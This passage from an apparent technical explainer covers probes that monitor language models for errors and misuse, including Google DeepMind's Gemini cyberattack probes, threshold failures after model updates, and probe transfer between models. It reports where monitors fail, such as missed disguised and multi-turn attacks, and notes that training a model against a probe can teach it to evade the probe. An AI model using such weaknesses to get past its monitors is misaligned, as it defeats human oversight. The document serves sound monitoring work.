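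The median rule suits their test sets, half of which were high-stakes cases. If only 5% of outputs are wrong, the median score falls among outputs that are almost all correct, so a team should instead send the second monitor the cases near the alarm threshold. A cascade also can't recover errors that the probe confidently scores low, because they never reach the second monitor. A text-reading monitor that can detect a risky topic may still miss a factual mistake.

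McKenzie and colleagues also found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the deployment data clearly improved their probes. In the Gemma-3 study, 50 examples helped very little. This may be because the stakes of a conversation are visible in its text, whereas an error depends on what the model knows.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of probes in a major product. It describes probes built at Google DeepMind that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes detect misuse by users, not errors by the model, but they had to work on real traffic that differed from their training data in several ways.

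The shift in prompt length did the most damage. The training prompts were short, while the long test prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens and hid the attack among whole code repositories. The table shows results for some of the classifiers. "Disguised attacks" are requests that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
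|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

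Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes the signal from a short attack until it can't be detected. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it had the same problem with so many tokens. Using the highest moving average detected the attacks but raised too many false alarms. It also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

The best compromise was to compute an attention-weighted average within every ten-token window and use the highest average. This worked on long prompts even though the detector was trained only on short ones. Training on long prompts also worked, but required 22 times the resources. Neither change solved the problem of multi-turn or disguised attacks.

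Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold by weighting different kinds of mistakes. They gave one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic the same weight as ten points of missed attacks, because attacks are rare and almost everyone affected by a false alarm is an ordinary user. They gave false alarms on harmless security questions one twenty-fifth the weight of those on ordinary traffic.

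The ten-token probe's error by this weighted measure was 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.18% for the averaging linear probe. A cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues report that this work informed the misuse probes Google DeepMind has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. The figures above come from test sets, not live traffic.

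### A worked case: from factual questions to a coding agent

Suppose a company has a linear probe that detects wrong answers to factual questions with an AUROC of 0.86. It wants to use the probe on a coding agent that answers developers' questions about software libraries in a sentence or two and also writes patches (changes to existing code). The company runs all the checks and labels 150 random outputs of each kind.

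| Check | Library questions | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| Past transfer tests | AUROC about 0.64, range 0.47 to 0.80 | The same |
| Error bound | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| Shift measurements | Activations fully distinguishable from the source; scores higher | The same |
| Accuracy estimated without labels | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Rehearsal on four other task families | AUROC 0.42 to 0.90 | The same |
| Probe on labelled outputs | AUROC 0.79 (0.69 to 0.89), 30 errors | AUROC 0.56 (0.46 to 0.66), 45 errors |
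| Token probabilities on the same outputs | AUROC 0.73 | AUROC 0.64 |
| Accuracy at the old threshold | 0.73 | 0.49 |

Several of these results conflict. For patches, the label-free estimate of accuracy is 0.84, but the labelled outputs give 0.49. The company uses the labelled figure because the label-free estimate can't detect a change in how scores relate to errors, and the rise in scores has probably inflated that estimate. At the old threshold, the probe flags 60% of correct patches.

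For library questions, the shift measurements look just as bad, but the probe ranks errors fairly well. The shift has mainly affected the threshold, which now flags 25% of correct answers instead of the intended 10%.

The past tests and the rehearsal suggested an AUROC of about 0.65, lower than the sample's 0.79. But they cover other tasks and their ranges are wider, so the sample takes priority. If the company had found only three or four errors, the earlier evidence would still matter. The error bound is above 1, so it doesn't affect the decision.

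The company resets the threshold for library questions to flag 12 of the 120 correct answers, which catches 13 of the 30 errors. It estimates that a wrong answer wastes an hour of a developer's time and that a review takes ten minutes. In 1,000 questions the monitor would catch about 87 errors, saving 87 hours, and its 167 alarms would take 28 hours to review. If the detection rate were 28% and the false alarm rate 16%, the unfavorable ends of their 95% intervals, the monitor would still save 56 hours for 31 hours of review. Because the company chose the threshold on these same outputs, it plans to confirm both rates on new labels.

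It therefore deploys the probe on library questions only. With so few errors, the probe's lead over token probabilities could be chance, so the next labelled batch will also be used to test a simple average of the two. Hybrid Back-Off would be a poor choice because most of the library questions lie beyond the median training distance, where it would use only token probabilities.

The company does not rely on the probe for patches. The probe's AUROC on them could easily be 0.5, and a cascade would then gain little because the cases the probe was uncertain about would be almost a random selection. For now, the company has a language model read every patch. Test suites can label patches with little effort, so the next step is to train a new probe on those labels. Klassert's results with native code probes make this worth trying.

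### Auditing with fresh labels

Once a monitor is running, reviewers see only flagged outputs, so an audit has to include a random sample of unflagged ones.

In the worked case, the detector would miss 113 errors in every 1,000 library questions. It would leave 833 answers unflagged, so 13.6% of those would be wrong. If the company labels 200 unflagged answers a month, it should find about 27 errors. If the error rate stayed the same, it would still find 36 or more by chance in about one month in 20. If the rate rose to 20%, it would find that many in about four months out of five.

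The error rate among unflagged outputs can rise because the probe has got worse or because the language model has. The error rate among flagged outputs helps to distinguish the two. If it rises as well, the model is probably making more mistakes. If it falls, the probe has probably become worse at ranking outputs.

### Alarms that need no labels

Monthly audits are slow, and some teams can't get labels for months. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose an alarm called D3M for such cases. It looks for inputs on which slightly different versions of a classifier, all plausible given the training data, start to disagree:

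1. **Train.** Give the classifier a final layer that represents a range of possible outputs for each input, so that the team can draw many versions of its predictions.
2. **Calibrate.** Draw many small batches from held-out source data. For each batch, find the version that disagrees most often with the classifier's usual predictions, and record its disagreement rate.
3. **Deploy.** Compute the same number for each batch of new inputs. Raise an alarm if it is above, say, the 90th percentile of the recorded rates.

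If that percentile is 18%, for example, a batch of 50 inputs triggers an alarm when at least one version disagrees with the usual predictions on ten or more of them. Without any shift, about 10% of batches would trigger a false alarm.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on shifts known to harm accuracy. The table shows how often it raised an alarm.

| Data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
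| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| Newly collected photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

D3M also raised few alarms on hospital records from later years, where the data had changed but accuracy had barely fallen. However, its detection rate varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points on the heart disease data at 50 inputs. Detectron, an older method, had a higher detection rate there, 82%, but it needs the training data and has to retrain models during monitoring.

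Nguyen and colleagues did not test D3M on language-model probes. Like other label-free methods, D3M can't detect when errors and correct outputs swap places. A team can use it to decide when to bring an audit forward, but not as a substitute for the audit.

### Re-testing when the model changes

Updating the language model changes the activations even if the task stays the same. Duan measured the effect on AUROC. Shire and Kim (2026) show in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that the threshold can fail while AUROC hardly changes. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless ones, and kept both when they replaced the model with a later version. The models had at most 9 billion parameters.

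The false alarm rate at least doubled in eight of nine comparisons, mostly between a base model and its chat version. In another nine, mostly between releases or training stages of chat models, it doubled in two and at least halved in one. The two groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the kind of update may not explain why the rate doubled more often in the first group.

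The largest increase in false alarms, from 1.01% to 15.12%, came when a chat version replaced the base Mistral-7B, although AUROC fell by only 0.006. A later update to the chat model instead cut the detection rate from 74% to 37%. AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973 with that update, so a team that checked only AUROC would have missed both failures.

The best safeguard is for the team to store the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold, run them through the updated model and count how many the probe flags. Across layers and updates in the first group, this caught 94% of the cases where the false alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 89% of the others. A check based on AUROC caught 2%. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores caught 97% but cleared only 54% of the others.

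Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false alarm rate to within 2% of its target, but resetting does not guarantee the old detection rate. On one dataset, the detection rate fell from 40% before the Mistral-7B update to 35% after it.

An error probe is harder to repair after a model update than a probe for harmful prompts. A harmful prompt stays harmful, but the new model may correct old mistakes or make new ones, so the old labels no longer apply. A team should keep a fixed set of questions with reference answers or automatic tests, grade the new model's answers to them, and measure both rates again. Training the model against the probe, for example by rewarding outputs that get low probe scores, can teach the model to evade the probe, which invalidates every earlier test.

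### Moving a probe to another model

When a team replaces its model with an unrelated one, the old probe usually doesn't work at all on the new model's activations. Two recent methods transfer a probe between models without new labels.

Alpman and Altun run 600 unlabelled sentences through two models and find the rotation that best matches the two sets of activations. They tested this on 30 pairs of models, using probes based on the difference between class averages. When the label depended only on the input, such as whether a prompt was unsafe, probes moved from one model to the other kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUROC of probes trained directly on the second model.

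In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) describe each input by its angular distances to a few hundred shared examples, called anchors, instead of matching the activations directly. They compute the angles after joining all the model's layers into one vector. The number of distances is the same for models of any size, so one probe can take the distances from any of them as input.

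These probes kept at least 85% of their above-chance AUROC on average, but the losses varied widely. For probes that predict which answer to a question is correct, AUROC fell from 0.962 to 0.959 on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and from 0.891 to 0.725 on TruthfulQA, a loss of over 40% of the above-chance score. When Alpman and Altun compared the two approaches on four tasks, their rotation scored 0.11 to 0.19 AUROC higher, depending on the kind of probe.

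Error detection is harder for both methods because the label depends on the model as well as the input. Alpman and Altun tested a similar problem, predicting whether a model will abandon its answer to agree with the user. Native logistic probes had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for moved ones. Probes based on class averages fell less, from 0.78 to 0.71. Part of the loss occurred because the models gave in on different prompts, which no mapping between activations could fix.

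Alpman and Altun recommend retraining the probe on the new model whenever the original texts are available. Even on tasks where the label depended only on the input, a probe moved from the old model did no better than one trained directly on the new model with at most four labels for unsafe prompts and 57 for maths problems. A team that can grade a few dozen of the new model's answers may therefore gain little from moving its old error probe.
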